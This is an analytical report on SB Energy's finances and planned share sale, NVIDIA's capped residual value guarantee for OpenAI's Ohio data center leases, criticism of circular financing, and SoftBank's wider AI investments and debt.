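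The company's power business is far too small to make up the difference. Its revenue was $177.1 million in the first nine months of 2026, 8 percent more than a year earlier. In September, Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) reported that first-half revenue had risen 66.4 percent. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) gives first-half revenue as $138.7 million, which leaves only about $38 million for the third quarter. The same calculation gives about $81 million for the third quarter of 2025. It is odd for third-quarter revenue to fall by more than half at a company that mostly sells solar power, because summer is usually its best season. Lower power prices or a change in the accounting value of its long-term contracts could explain the drop.

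Most of SB Energy's $1.91 billion loss in the nine months used no cash. An increase in the estimated value of warrants to buy its shares accounted for $1.2 billion, and paying staff in shares accounted for $594 million. Without these items, the loss was $117 million. Kotak Neo's *SB Energy Files For US IPO, Eyes Nasdaq Listing* reports a loss of about $3.2 billion for the first half alone, so the company seems to have made an accounting profit in the third quarter, most likely because the estimated value of the warrants fell.

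SB Energy would receive the $439 billion in its backlog over decades, but it would have to pay for the buildings first, and later for interest, taxes and upkeep. The backlog and spending figures are both management estimates that assume the projects go ahead.

In May, Bloomberg reported that SB Energy had raised more than $1.8 billion over the previous year from SoftBank, OpenAI and Ares Management, an American investment firm. That is about 1 percent of what the data centers would cost.

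### How a developer borrows against a lease

A data center developer usually sets up a separate company for each building. This company owns the building and the lease, and little else. Banks lend it money in stages during construction, and the developer pays the rest of the cost. Once the tenant moves in, the rent covers the running costs and loan payments before the developer receives anything. The developer can then replace the construction loan with cheaper long-term debt, often by selling bonds to insurers and pension funds.

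If the tenant stops paying rent, the lenders can seize the building, but they usually cannot demand the rest of their money from the parent company. They therefore study the tenant's finances at least as closely as the landlord's. A 20-year lease with Microsoft or Google would be good security because both companies have large profits and high credit ratings. OpenAI is growing quickly but still relies partly on investors' money, and the lenders would have to trust it to keep paying rent into the 2050s.

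NVIDIA gives the same reason for stepping in, arguing in its published answers about the deal that leading AI labs often grow faster than their balance sheets and credit records can support. These labs lack the investment-grade credit that many insurers and pension funds require before they lend. According to Kotak Neo, Rich Hossfeld of SB Energy said that NVIDIA's participation could help the company borrow on investment-grade terms.

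The building is weaker collateral than an office block or a warehouse, because few other companies could use a building that large. Under the contract with NVIDIA, the landlord agreed to sign the lease "if and only if" NVIDIA provided the guarantee, which shows how much SB Energy needed outside support.

### How NVIDIA's guarantee works

NVIDIA's promise is a residual value guarantee, a form of support also common in car leasing. The guarantor promises that an asset will be worth at least a set amount and pays the difference if it turns out to be worth less. NVIDIA (2026) described the terms in its quarterly report of 26 August and attached the standard form of the contract, with many of the numbers blacked out. There is a guarantee for each of nine data centers, which together have about 4.25 GW-IT. For any one of them, the process would run as follows:

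1. SB Energy finishes the building and OpenAI's lease begins. The guarantee for that building generally takes effect then. NVIDIA expects the first to start in its fiscal year 2029, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029.
2. OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses certain lease and power payments and does not make them up in time. SB Energy must warn NVIDIA, which may pay on OpenAI's behalf and keep the lease alive.
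3. If NVIDIA does not do so, and SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to use it, NVIDIA's obligations are triggered. NVIDIA gets time to check the claim, and covers certain costs while it does.
4. NVIDIA picks one of its remedies, such as taking over the lease or having SB Energy look for a new tenant or a buyer.
5. NVIDIA pays the shortfall, if there is one. It owes nothing for the lost value of the building if it takes over the lease.

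NVIDIA would pay roughly the gap between a lease's "guaranteed minimum value" and what SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or a sale, according to NVIDIA's securities filing of 17 August, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). Split equally, the $105 billion cap would be about $11.7 billion per building. If OpenAI defaulted soon after a building opened and SB Energy sold it for $8 billion, NVIDIA would owe about $3.7 billion; at a sale price of $12 billion, it would owe nothing.

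SB Energy has sources of payment other than NVIDIA. The tenant is an OpenAI affiliate, and its parent has guaranteed the whole lease. SB Energy must pursue that parent and any insurance for lost rent at the same time as it claims from NVIDIA, and whatever it collects from them reduces the maximum NVIDIA can owe. It must also use up the tenant's security deposit and any reserve for loan payments before asking NVIDIA for unpaid lease and power costs.

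OpenAI has separately agreed to repay NVIDIA for anything it pays out under the guarantee. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* points out that this promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent, and insolvency is one of the two events that trigger the guarantee.

The headline of that article separates rent from buildings too sharply. The main payment depends on a building's value, but NVIDIA describes its guarantees as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments", and it would have to pay some of those costs while it decided what to do. The guaranteed value includes power and transmission costs as well as the data centers. This gives AEP some indirect protection for its new lines, because SB Energy might still have money to pay for them if OpenAI defaulted. But NVIDIA would pay the landlord rather than AEP, and the protection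 would start only as buildings opened.

#### How the guarantee shrinks and ends

NVIDIA's exposure grows as buildings open, then falls over each building's 20-year lease. The companies have not published the schedule. If the guaranteed value fell evenly, an $11.7 billion guarantee would shrink to about $5.8 billion after ten years and to nothing after twenty. The nine buildings are to open between 2028 and 2030, so the guarantee on the first would already be shrinking when the last was finished. NVIDIA's total exposure would therefore peak at around $100 billion, slightly under the cap.

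A guarantee can also end early if OpenAI properly ends a lease, provides a suitable guarantee from a bank or insurer, or earns a high enough credit rating. In the last case, lenders would depend on OpenAI alone. The published form has no visible provision for restoring the guarantee if OpenAI later lost that rating. A lender making a 20-year loan would want to know whether a redacted passage deals with this.

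In August, Universal Asset Owners called the guaranteed minimum values and the required credit rating "the whole risk" and expected NVIDIA to reveal both with its quarterly report. NVIDIA withheld both and also blacked out the terms of a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" (RFS means "ready for service"). The name suggests that someone may owe money on an unfinished building, but the published text does not show who or how much.

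NVIDIA could easily afford the guarantee today. It earned $118 billion in the six months to 26 July, more than the entire cap. But the Ohio commitment is 30 times the size of its similar guarantees for other data center customers, which total $3.5 billion.

### Where the $250 billion figure came from

The earlier figure of $250 billion comes from a Wall Street Journal report in late July. According to The Next Web, the Journal reported that NVIDIA was discussing a guarantee of roughly that amount for all 10 gigawatts, and NVIDIA's shares fell 5 percent. NVIDIA does not appear to have announced or signed anything of that size.

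The final cap was $145 billion lower (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*), mostly because it covers less of the campus. If $250 billion was the amount for 8 GW-IT, the same rate would give about $133 billion for 4.25 GW-IT. The remaining $28 billion of the reduction reflects a lower cap per megawatt.

NVIDIA has an option to support about 3.8 GW-IT more. At the current rate, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total to $199 billion, much closer to the original figure.

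### NVIDIA's and OpenAI's stakes in SB Energy

NVIDIA has agreed to invest $3 billion in SB Energy in two halves. Quartr describes one as a prepaid forward, in which the buyer pays first and receives the shares later, and the other as a private purchase of shares at the time of the public sale. This explains why the August announcement mentioned only $1.5 billion. NVIDIA wrote then that it would invest that sum "now", which fits the prepaid half. The other half depends on the public sale, so a delay to the sale would also delay that half.

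The August announcement linked the investment to SB Energy's growth and its commitments to the Ohio community. In the S-1, SB Energy says it intends to use the money for "general corporate purposes", so it could spend it in Texas or on solar farms.

OpenAI became a shareholder earlier and on better terms. In January, OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million, according to SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*. That month, SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants to buy close to 4 million shares at one cent each, or about $40,000 in total. SB Energy valued the warrants at $3.6 billion when it issued them and at $5.5 billion on 30 June.

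OpenAI received these warrants for the Milam County lease, not for the Ohio leases it signed seven months later. SB Energy treats them as a discount, and w.media reports that the company will subtract their cost from its lease revenue over the life of the lease. If Milam's rent matches the average for SB Energy's data centers and its lease also lasts 20 years, OpenAI would pay about $37 billion there. The original $3.6 billion would then be a discount of about 10 percent.

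OpenAI still benefits from progress in Ohio because the campus accounts for most of SB Energy's expected business, and therefore much of the value of its shares. About 1.73 million of the warrants, worth roughly $2.4 billion at the June valuation, vest (become usable) when SB Energy completes its share sale.

The warrants give OpenAI only a weak reason to want its landlord to succeed. Even at $5.5 billion, they are worth less than four months of the estimated rent on the finished Ohio campus, so protecting their value would be a poor reason to keep paying if OpenAI no longer needed the space.

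### The planned share sale

SB Energy has not fixed the size of its initial public offering (IPO). Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files* (2026) gives a figure of up to $5 billion, while Latitude Media cites a reported target of $5 billion to $7 billion. In August, SB Energy was working with its bankers on a listing as early as September.

That date passed. In October, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might list in December or wait until 2027. SB Energy kept the plan active on 19 November by amending its S-1 to update the accounts, but it cannot sell shares until the registration takes effect, as it noted in September.

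The reason for the delay isn't public. SB Energy may have wanted to wait until it could show investors its third-quarter results or had collected its first data center rent. Demand for shares in AI infrastructure companies may also have been weaker than its bankers had hoped.

Investors have bought shares in younger businesses than SB Energy. Latitude Media compares SB Energy with Fermi America, a Texas power and data center developer that filed to go public in 2025 with no revenue and no customers. It also mentions CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers and raised $1.5 billion when it listed in 2025. CoreWeave's share price has since more than doubled, but the company already had revenue and customers when it listed. SB Energy falls between the two, with a signed tenant and a working solar business but no finished data center.

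Most of the proceeds from the share sale would go to general corporate purposes, including construction. SB Energy plans to repay one existing group of loans, about $473 million, by borrowing under a new credit facility rather than using those proceeds.

### Rent, cost and guarantee per megawatt

The totals are easier to judge per megawatt of IT capacity. SB Energy has 8,827 megawatts under contract in Ohio and at its two Texas sites.

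| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent per megawatt | $430 billion ÷ 8,827 MW ÷ 20 years | $2.4 million |
| Building cost per megawatt | $173 billion ÷ 8,827 MW | $19.6 million |
| Yearly rent as a share of building cost | $2.4 million ÷ $19.6 million | about 12% |
| NVIDIA's cap per megawatt covered | $105 billion ÷ 4,250 MW | $24.7 million |
| Share sale as a share of data center spending | $5–7 billion ÷ $173 billion | about 3–4% |

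These are averages across all three sites, and they assume every lease lasts 20 years with level rent. They also treat the whole data center backlog as rent. If part of it is electricity charges that SB Energy passes on to a supplier, less would be left to repay lenders. The cost figure could be too low for Ohio, because the $173 billion may leave out money SB Energy has already spent on the two Texas sites. If all of the $173 billion were for Ohio, the cost would be $21.6 million per megawatt.

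At the average cost, the first 800 megawatts in Ohio would cost $12.5 billion to $15.7 billion, depending on whether OpenAI meant grid supply or computer capacity. In March, an SB Energy official estimated $10 billion. Either the estimate has risen or the first phase is cheaper than average, possibly because it relies mostly on AEP's existing equipment.

Without interest or running costs, rent at 12 percent of the buildings' cost would repay that cost in about eight years. But suppose SB Energy borrows 85 percent of the cost, or $16.7 million per megawatt, and repays it in equal yearly installments over 20 years. At 7 percent interest, it would owe about $1.57 million per megawatt each year, and the rent would cover that 1.5 times before running costs. At 9 percent, it would owe $1.83 million, and the rent would cover that only 1.3 times. These rates are illustrations, but the two-point difference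 would cost SB Energy about $1.1 billion a year on the first 4.25 GW-IT. A guarantee that lowers its interest rate is therefore worth a great deal even if NVIDIA never pays a claim.

The cap is also surprisingly large. At $24.7 million per megawatt, it is about a quarter higher than the average cost of the buildings. NVIDIA emphasizes that its support does not cover "the full cost of the site". This is true if the site includes the computers, which cost roughly twice as much as the buildings. But the cap looks generous for lenders financing only the buildings. It is this high partly because the guaranteed value includes power and transmission costs, and it may also allow for interest during construction.

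The harder problem is raising the money that SB Energy has to put in itself. If lenders provided 85 percent of the $173 billion, SB Energy would need another $26 billion. A $7 billion share sale would cover only about a quarter of that, and NVIDIA's $3 billion and the company's free cash would bring the total to about $11 billion at most. SB Energy wouldn't need the full amount at once, and it could sell part of each finished building to pay for the next. It could also sell more shares later or ask SoftBank for money.

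### Is this circular financing?

The most common criticism of the arrangement is that the supplier, the tenant and the landlord are paying one another. Axios (2026) described SB Energy as "awash in a sea of circular financing". NVIDIA, the supplier, is investing in SB Energy, the landlord. SB Energy is building data centers for OpenAI, the tenant, and OpenAI will fill the Ohio campus with NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA is also a major investor in OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE.

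Critics worry that such deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is. Reuters' Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, call the Ohio deal the latest case of NVIDIA financing the infrastructure around its own chips, which helps create demand for them. Hong asks whether the investment or the revenue came first. Axios expected the August announcement to revive fears of an AI bubble that could threaten the wider financial system. The price of insurance against an NVIDIA default had already reached a record in July because of concerns about circular financing, according to The Next Web.

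NVIDIA denies that the deal is circular, saying that "OpenAI will pay the lease." It compares the guarantee to reserving scarce chip components years ahead, and expects each generation of chips in the first 4.25 GW-IT to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. NVIDIA believes that if OpenAI left, another company would take the space, because NVIDIA chips run many kinds of software. Google gave Anthropic similar credit support in July.

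NVIDIA's explanation of where the cash comes from holds up well. Its $3 billion investment in SB Energy is at most 2 percent of the revenue it expects from one generation of chips at the site, so little of that revenue could be NVIDIA's own money coming back through SB Energy. Outside lenders have to provide most of the money for the buildings, and OpenAI has to pay the rent. The guarantee costs NVIDIA nothing as long as OpenAI pays. NVIDIA's explanation is less complete about OpenAI, which plans to pay partly with money from investors, including NVIDIA.

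The criticism is stronger when it concerns risk. Universal Asset Owners observes that NVIDIA's revenue depends on the tenant it is guaranteeing, while the value of the buildings depends on demand for NVIDIA's products. A slump in AI could at once make OpenAI default, leave few companies looking for space, lower the price of the buildings and cut NVIDIA's chip sales. NVIDIA would face its largest claims when it was least able to pay them. About a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the first half of its fiscal year came from gains on shares it owns, and those gains would probably turn into losses too.

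A slump would not necessarily ruin NVIDIA. The nine leases start at different times, the guaranteed amounts fall each year, and a finished building with a strong grid connection would still be worth something. Universal Asset Owners, despite its criticism, says the guarantee could lapse quietly once OpenAI's credit improves and come to be seen as a cheap way to get infrastructure built. That is plausible if OpenAI keeps growing for several more years.

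### Which risks stay with SB Energy and its lenders

Under the guarantee, NVIDIA will absorb much of the loss if OpenAI defaults on any of the first nine buildings after that building opens. Because NVIDIA is far richer than OpenAI, this should make long-term loans on finished buildings much easier to get.

The guarantee gives construction lenders much less help. They will have lent the most just before a building opens, when the guarantee has generally not yet started, so SB Energy and its banks bear the losses from overruns and delays. If SB Energy decides that a building is not feasible to develop, the guarantee form allows the two companies to agree to drop it, which ends NVIDIA's guarantee for that building. Banks often ask for a completion guarantee in such cases, which is a promise from a parent company or contractor to finish the work at its own expense. None has been announced for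 Ohio.

OpenAI also has to finance the computers. If it could not pay for the chips, the completed building would be empty even with a guaranteed lease. OpenAI would still owe rent, so trouble raising money for chips could cause the default that NVIDIA has insured against.

The guarantee also does not yet cover the other eight buildings, which would cost about $74 billion at the average rate. NVIDIA can exercise its option in phases, so it could see how OpenAI pays for the first buildings before committing to more. SB Energy cannot wait as long, because OpenAI expects the whole campus to be finished by 2032 and the later buildings will need loans well before then.

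## How does the project fit SoftBank's other AI plans in the United States?

The Ohio campus is ten times the size of SB Energy's other two data center projects combined. SoftBank presents it as part of a larger plan that also includes AI models, chips and robots. None of the American data centers SoftBank leads was known to be running by late 2026. Most of SoftBank's exposure to the campus comes through the tenant, OpenAI. SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, far more than it is known to have invested in SB Energy.

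### What SoftBank took on in Stargate

Stargate is a program to build data centers for OpenAI. Masayoshi Son announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The partners planned to spend $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, and later described the goal as 10 gigawatts. Son became chairman, and OpenAI took operational responsibility. SoftBank took financial responsibility, which meant raising the $500 billion. It did not promise to pay that sum itself, and much of the money would have to come from lenders and other investors.

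The first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas. Oracle developed it with a smaller company, Crusoe, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026). In September 2025 the partners added five more sites. Oracle was to develop three of them, in Texas, New Mexico and the Midwest. SoftBank was to develop the other two, at Lordstown in northeastern Ohio and in Milam County, Texas. The partners expected those two to reach as much as 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, by about March 2027.

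SoftBank is unlikely to meet that date. As of 19 November 2026, SB Energy had no data center in operation, and its three contracted projects did not include Lordstown. When SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, presented the company's data centers in August, he described two American projects, in Pike County and Milam County, and left out Lordstown, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call* (2026). So far, SoftBank has contributed more to Stargate by investing in OpenAI than by building data centers.

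### Does Ohio count toward Stargate?

The Ohio campus may be part of Stargate, but none of the partners appears to have said so outright. The best evidence is a January 2026 statement from SB Energy, published by OpenAI (2026), which describes the two companies' partnership "as part of Stargate" and mentions several multi-gigawatt campuses that SB Energy was developing. Ohio was probably one of them, because the Department of Energy had proposed leasing land at the Portsmouth site two months earlier. But SB Energy did not name Ohio, and OpenAI signed its leases there only in August. Newswav's *SoftBank hires banks for US IPOs of SB Energy* also calls SB Energy a Stargate partner, but that does not establish whether each of its projects is part of Stargate.

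Son's remarks in March point the other way, because he contrasted the campus with Stargate as though Ohio were a second $500 billion program.

Whether the Ohio campus counts toward Stargate affects how much SoftBank and OpenAI appear to be building. If it does, its 10 gigawatts would meet the whole Stargate target without Abilene or any other site. If it doesn't, the two programs total 20 gigawatts and $1 trillion. The partners have not supported either total, so it is safer not to add the figures.

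### Milam County and Cosmos

SB Energy's two Texas projects are the best guide to what it can build, because it has started both.

OpenAI chose SB Energy in January to build and operate the Milam County data center, which both companies described as a 1.2-gigawatt site. SB Energy now reports 753 megawatts of IT capacity there. At the Ohio project's ratio of total power to computer power, that capacity would require about 940 megawatts. The rest of the 1.2 gigawatts could be a margin or room for later buildings, or the design may have changed. SB Energy also planned to build new generation for Milam, so it is attempting to combine power and computing there as in Ohio, but on a smaller scale. In August, Goto reported that construction of the first building was on schedule.

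Cosmos is much smaller and has a different kind of customer. On 20 March 2026, the day of the ceremony in Piketon, a company tied to SB Energy bought the site, a 156-acre former 3M campus in Austin that had been empty since 2019. Four Points News, a local newspaper, reports that SB Energy's spokesperson repeatedly described the site as a research and development center, while the company's S-1 calls it a data center dozens of times. Both uses are possible, since Graphcore, a chip company SoftBank owns, has put its American engineering headquarters there. According to the S-1, Cosmos has all its main construction permits, and the city's utility is finishing its grid connection.

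A SoftBank affiliate has leased Cosmos for 15 years at an expected total rent of about $2.5 billion. That is about $3.3 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity, compared with an average of $2.4 million across SB Energy's data centers. Small data centers often cost more per megawatt to run, which may explain the difference. But the landlord and tenant belong to the same group, so the rent is weak evidence of what an outside customer would pay.

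In May, SB Energy borrowed $999 million for Cosmos by selling high-yield notes, which are bonds rated below investment grade. The law firm Milbank (2026), which advised on the sale, called it SB Energy's largest project financing to date. The amount borrowed is about $20 million per megawatt of IT capacity, almost the same as the average building cost the company expects.

| | Cosmos | Milam County | PORTS-Pike |
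|---|---|---|---|
| IT capacity | 50 MW | 753 MW | 8,024 MW |
| Size relative to Cosmos | 1 | 15 | 160 |
| Tenant | SoftBank affiliate | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Status on 19 November 2026 | Under construction | Under construction | Contracted, not under construction |
| First capacity expected | Late 2026 | Not given | 2028 |

An average building in Ohio would have about 470 megawatts of IT capacity, more than nine times as much as Cosmos and over 60 percent as much as all of Milam. At SB Energy's average cost, it would take about $9.2 billion to build. The company would therefore have to raise roughly nine times its record project financing for each of its 17 Ohio buildings. To finish by 2032, it would have to add about 1.6 gigawatts of IT capacity a year from 2028, slightly more than twice Milam's total capacity.

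If the Milam data center in Texas opens on time and OpenAI starts paying rent, lenders will be able to judge SB Energy on a large finished project before then. A delay at Milam would be a bad sign for Ohio, where the power supply is much more complicated.

In its mid-2026 permit request, SB Energy reported a pipeline of 19 gigawatts of IT capacity and 17 gigawatts of generation. A pipeline is a developer's list of prospective projects, many of which never get built. The three campuses account for 8.8 gigawatts of IT capacity, so if the pipeline includes them, about 10 gigawatts has no announced tenant.

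### SB Neo and the other 10 gigawatts

SoftBank's own SB Neo could use some of that space. It is a "neocloud", a company that rents out computers built for AI work. SoftBank and its telecom subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., planned to set it up in Delaware in July 2026. SoftBank Corp. would own 51 percent and include SB Neo in its accounts, and SoftBank would own the other 49 percent directly.

SB Neo plans to start selling computing power to large American businesses in the year ending March 2028 and later expand to a "10-gigawatt scale". In the announcement by SoftBank Group (2026), Junichi Miyakawa, who runs SoftBank Corp., referred to its parent company's "steady progress toward securing 10 gigawatts of power", which means SoftBank did not have all of it yet. He didn't name a site, but the Ohio campus was the only 10-gigawatt project SoftBank had announced in the United States.

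If Miyakawa meant Ohio, the plan was soon out of date, because OpenAI leased the entire campus in August, within weeks of SB Neo's planned founding. SB Neo's first service is due by March 2028. The only capacity a SoftBank company is known to have leased for that period is Cosmos, at 50 megawatts, and it isn't clear that SB Neo is the affiliate renting it. Fifty megawatts would be a normal size for a new cloud company, though far less than the Ohio campus's 10 gigawatts.

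Goto said in August that SB Energy would supply power to data centers held by a special-purpose company, and SB Neo would sell the computing as a cloud service. Unlike in the Ohio arrangement, SoftBank's own companies would have to obtain the chips, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars for a campus the size of Ohio's. SoftBank Corp. (2026) reported that SB Neo would expand in phases "while maintaining financial soundness", which suggests it will not attempt anything close to that scale soon.

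SB Neo could still be useful to SB Energy as a second large tenant. If OpenAI gave up a building, SB Neo could take the space and rent the computers to other companies. But it would need customers of its own to pay the rent, and they would be hardest to find in the kind of slump that might make OpenAI leave.

### How the holdings are meant to fit together

Goto divides SoftBank's AI strategy into four areas: chips, AI models, data centers with their power supply, and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that use AI. He argues that each area helps the others. More data centers let OpenAI train better models and serve more customers. Those data centers need more processors, which brings in money for Arm, a chip designer majority-owned by SoftBank. Better models make more capable robots possible.

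OpenAI is the most expensive part of the plan. SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion in it by the end of September. A final $10 billion brings the total to $64.6 billion, according to Guandian New Media's *SoftBank Posts ¥1.12 Trillion Second-Quarter Loss* (2026), a Chinese news report. Goto expected that last payment to raise SoftBank's stake to 13 percent.

Arm had revenue of $1.3 billion in the April–June quarter, 22 percent more than a year earlier. It has traditionally licensed its designs to other chip companies, but it is now bringing out its own data center processor. Goto claimed this chip could save up to $10 billion in capital spending per gigawatt compared with x86 processors, which use an older design and are made by Intel and AMD. SoftBank also agreed in March 2025 to buy Ampere, which makes Arm-based server processors, for $6.5 billion in cash. SoftBank Group linked that purchase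 to Stargate.

In Ohio, SoftBank's chips and data centers are less connected than Goto suggests. NVIDIA's exclusive right to supply the campus appears to exclude processors from Ampere and Graphcore, as well as Arm's own chip. Arm would probably still earn royalties, because NVIDIA uses Arm designs in its own processors, but these would be a small part of what OpenAI spends on equipment. SoftBank gave up a large potential customer for its chip companies when SB Energy accepted NVIDIA's terms, though without NVIDIA's guarantee there might have been no lease.

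SoftBank's other purchases are easier to connect to construction. In late 2025 it agreed to pay about $4 billion for DigitalBridge, an investment firm that specializes in data centers and telecom networks, and about $5.4 billion for the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering company. It is also preparing to list a robotics business called Roze, which Newswav includes among companies whose machines could help build and run data centers. SoftBank has not announced a plan to use robots in Ohio, though they would be valuable there if they shortened construction.

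These purchases came quickly. AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings* reports that SoftBank invested more than $40 billion in nine months of its 2025 financial year. SoftBank is also planning data centers in France, where the company expects to spend €45 billion on the first 3.1 gigawatts by 2031. Goto told investors that a data center in the United States or Japan can need twice as much capital as one in France, which has spare electricity, because the developer must also build power plants. Japan is supposed to pay for the plants in Ohio. If that money didn't arrive, SoftBank would have to pay for them itself or find someone else to do so.

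### What SoftBank has at stake in Ohio

SoftBank has not published a figure for its total exposure to the campus, and adding up the known pieces would be misleading because they are of very different kinds.

| Link to the campus | Known amount | How closely it depends on Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in SB Energy | $500 million invested in January 2026; earlier sums not included | Ohio is about nine-tenths of contracted data center capacity |
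| Completion or other parent guarantee | None announced | Would make SoftBank directly liable |
| Gas plants, through an affiliate | A reduced fee; no ownership | Entirely |
| Power equipment | $9.48 billion paid by 30 September | Share for Ohio disputed |
| Lease of Cosmos, through an affiliate | About $2.5 billion over 15 years | Not part of Ohio, but supports SB Energy |
| Shares in OpenAI | $64.6 billion invested; about 13 percent | OpenAI is the only tenant |

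SoftBank's shares in SB Energy could be worth much more than it paid. SiliconANGLE cites a Reuters report that SB Energy might seek a valuation above $50 billion when it goes public. Most of that value would depend on buildings SB Energy hasn't started. If the company failed, some other investors would be repaid before SoftBank. The investment firm Ares put in $800 million as redeemable preferred equity, which normally has to be repaid before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

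SoftBank could currently let SB Energy fail and lose only what it had invested. Under a completion guarantee, SoftBank would have to pay to finish a building even if costs doubled.

The power equipment is the most disputed item. In its financial report, SoftBank linked the purchases partly to Ohio. But *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that SoftBank later called its $3.7 billion equipment loss "completely unrelated" to Ohio. Both statements could be true if SoftBank kept the turbines meant for Ohio and gave up others. Goto explained in Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) that the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment.

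SoftBank's 13 percent stake in OpenAI is far larger than any of these investments. OpenAI's funding round in early 2026 valued the company at about $850 billion, which would make the stake worth roughly $110 billion. SoftBank did not buy the shares to support the campus, but a failure at OpenAI would damage both investments.

### SoftBank's debt

SoftBank judges its financial safety by its loan-to-value ratio, its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. The ratio was 13 percent at the end of June, and the company's policy is to keep it below 25 percent in normal times. Goto called the June level "very safe" and suggested that SoftBank might need to invest more.

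His figures imply holdings of about ¥83 trillion and net debt of about ¥10.8 trillion, or $68 billion. But the value of the holdings can change quickly. By the time Goto spoke in August, SoftBank estimated that its net asset value, the holdings minus the debt, had fallen from ¥72.3 trillion to ¥58.3 trillion. If the debt had not changed, the ratio would have risen to about 16 percent. Paying the last $10 billion to OpenAI would raise it to between 17 and 18 percent.

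From there, writing off the whole OpenAI stake would take the ratio to about 23 percent, just inside SoftBank's limit. SoftBank could therefore lose its largest AI bet and still own much more than it owed. But this assumes that every other holding keeps its August value. If OpenAI collapsed, investors would probably also sell Arm and Intel, whose shares have risen partly because of AI. SoftBank's Intel stake, bought for about $2 billion in 2025, gained ¥1.3 trillion in one quarter of 2026 and could lose value just as fast.

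SoftBank has kept borrowing since June. On 5 August it signed a two-year, $10 billion loan secured on its OpenAI shares, according to a Chinese report, Securities Times' *Trillion-Yen Giant Plunges, Japanese Stocks Fall* (2026). If those shares fall sharply in value, the borrower must put up cash or repay early. SoftBank has guaranteed the loan, so the banks can also claim against the parent company.

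The lenders seem to have been cautious about these shares. Dong's *S&P Downgrades Oracle's Bonds, Naming OpenAI a "Credit Risk"* reported in July that SoftBank had cut the planned loan from $10 billion to $6 billion because banks found it hard to value a company that isn't publicly traded. A month later SoftBank had the full $10 billion, possibly because of its own guarantee.

In September, SoftBank raised more than $11 billion from bonds rated below investment grade, which Wilkins calls the largest corporate sale of its kind. It had ¥2.3 trillion in cash at the end of June, enough to repay the ¥1.5 trillion of bonds due over the following two years. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) shows $33.5 billion of cash across the group in March, including cash held by subsidiaries with their own needs, but even all of that would cover less than a fifth of SB Energy's planned spending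 on data centers, including the campus.

S&P rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade. Eastmoney's *S&P Revises SoftBank Group's Outlook to Stable* (2026) reported that S&P raised the outlook from negative to stable on 16 July, meaning it no longer thought a downgrade especially likely. Wilkins wrote in November of "ratings downgrades" without naming an agency or date, so the rating could have changed since July. Even at BB+, a SoftBank guarantee would be worth less to cautious lenders than one from NVIDIA, which helps explain why SB Energy needed outside support.

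Investors have been more worried than S&P was in July. In August, insuring SoftBank's debt against default for five years cost about 3.5 percent of the insured amount each year, the most for any Japanese company. By October, SoftBank's market value had halved from its peak. Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026) attributed the fall to borrowing costs, debt and competition in AI. SoftBank then reported a loss of ¥1.115 trillion for July to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years.

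### Control of scarce power, or a second bet on OpenAI?

SoftBank's case for the campus begins with a shortage of data centers and electricity. Goto said in August that data centers were in overwhelmingly short supply and that AI would grow more slowly without them. AI companies are also competing for electricity, and Bloomberg describes them investing in suppliers and power plants to get it. A company with a 10-gigawatt site and a plan to power it would own something AI developers need.

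On this view, the Ohio campus also protects SoftBank against trouble at OpenAI. If Anthropic or Google won most of OpenAI's customers, SoftBank's OpenAI shares would lose value, but the winner would need more computing power, and SB Energy could rent it the buildings. The campus would then be a bet on AI in general, which is useful for an investor that has already put so much into a single developer.

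That argument works best for finished buildings with a power supply, and SB Energy has none in Ohio. It also overstates SoftBank's control. Others are to own the gas plants and the new lines, OpenAI has leased all the computer capacity, and NVIDIA has a say in who would replace OpenAI in the first nine buildings. SoftBank's strongest position is its control of the developer, which holds the land lease and the contracts, but this doesn't let SoftBank send the electricity wherever it likes.

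The opposing view is that SoftBank is betting on OpenAI twice. Axios called SB Energy's reliance on solving OpenAI's power problem "a precarious perch". Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) described SoftBank's own results in May as increasingly dependent on OpenAI, which was facing stronger competition and reportedly missing its highest internal targets. S&P analyst Makiko Yoshimura told Securities Times that OpenAI was very fragile. Son denies that he has invested too much and expects the AI revolution to be 50 times the size of the internet bubble.

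Oracle also depends heavily on OpenAI, which accounted for about half of its $638 billion in contracted future business. Dong reports that S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, on 12 July and named OpenAI as a key credit risk. S&P noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare data centers for their own work if a customer left, while Oracle would struggle to. SB Energy depends on OpenAI even more than Oracle does, because OpenAI has leased nearly all of SB Energy's contracted capacity. It would also find it harder to reuse spare data centers, because SB Neo, the SoftBank company most likely to need them, has barely begun.

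For the next few years, the second view fits the facts better. If OpenAI ran into trouble during construction, SoftBank could lose money on its shares while SB Energy was left with unfinished buildings and no rent. The Ohio campus might offer protection only later, once the buildings have power and another company could move in.

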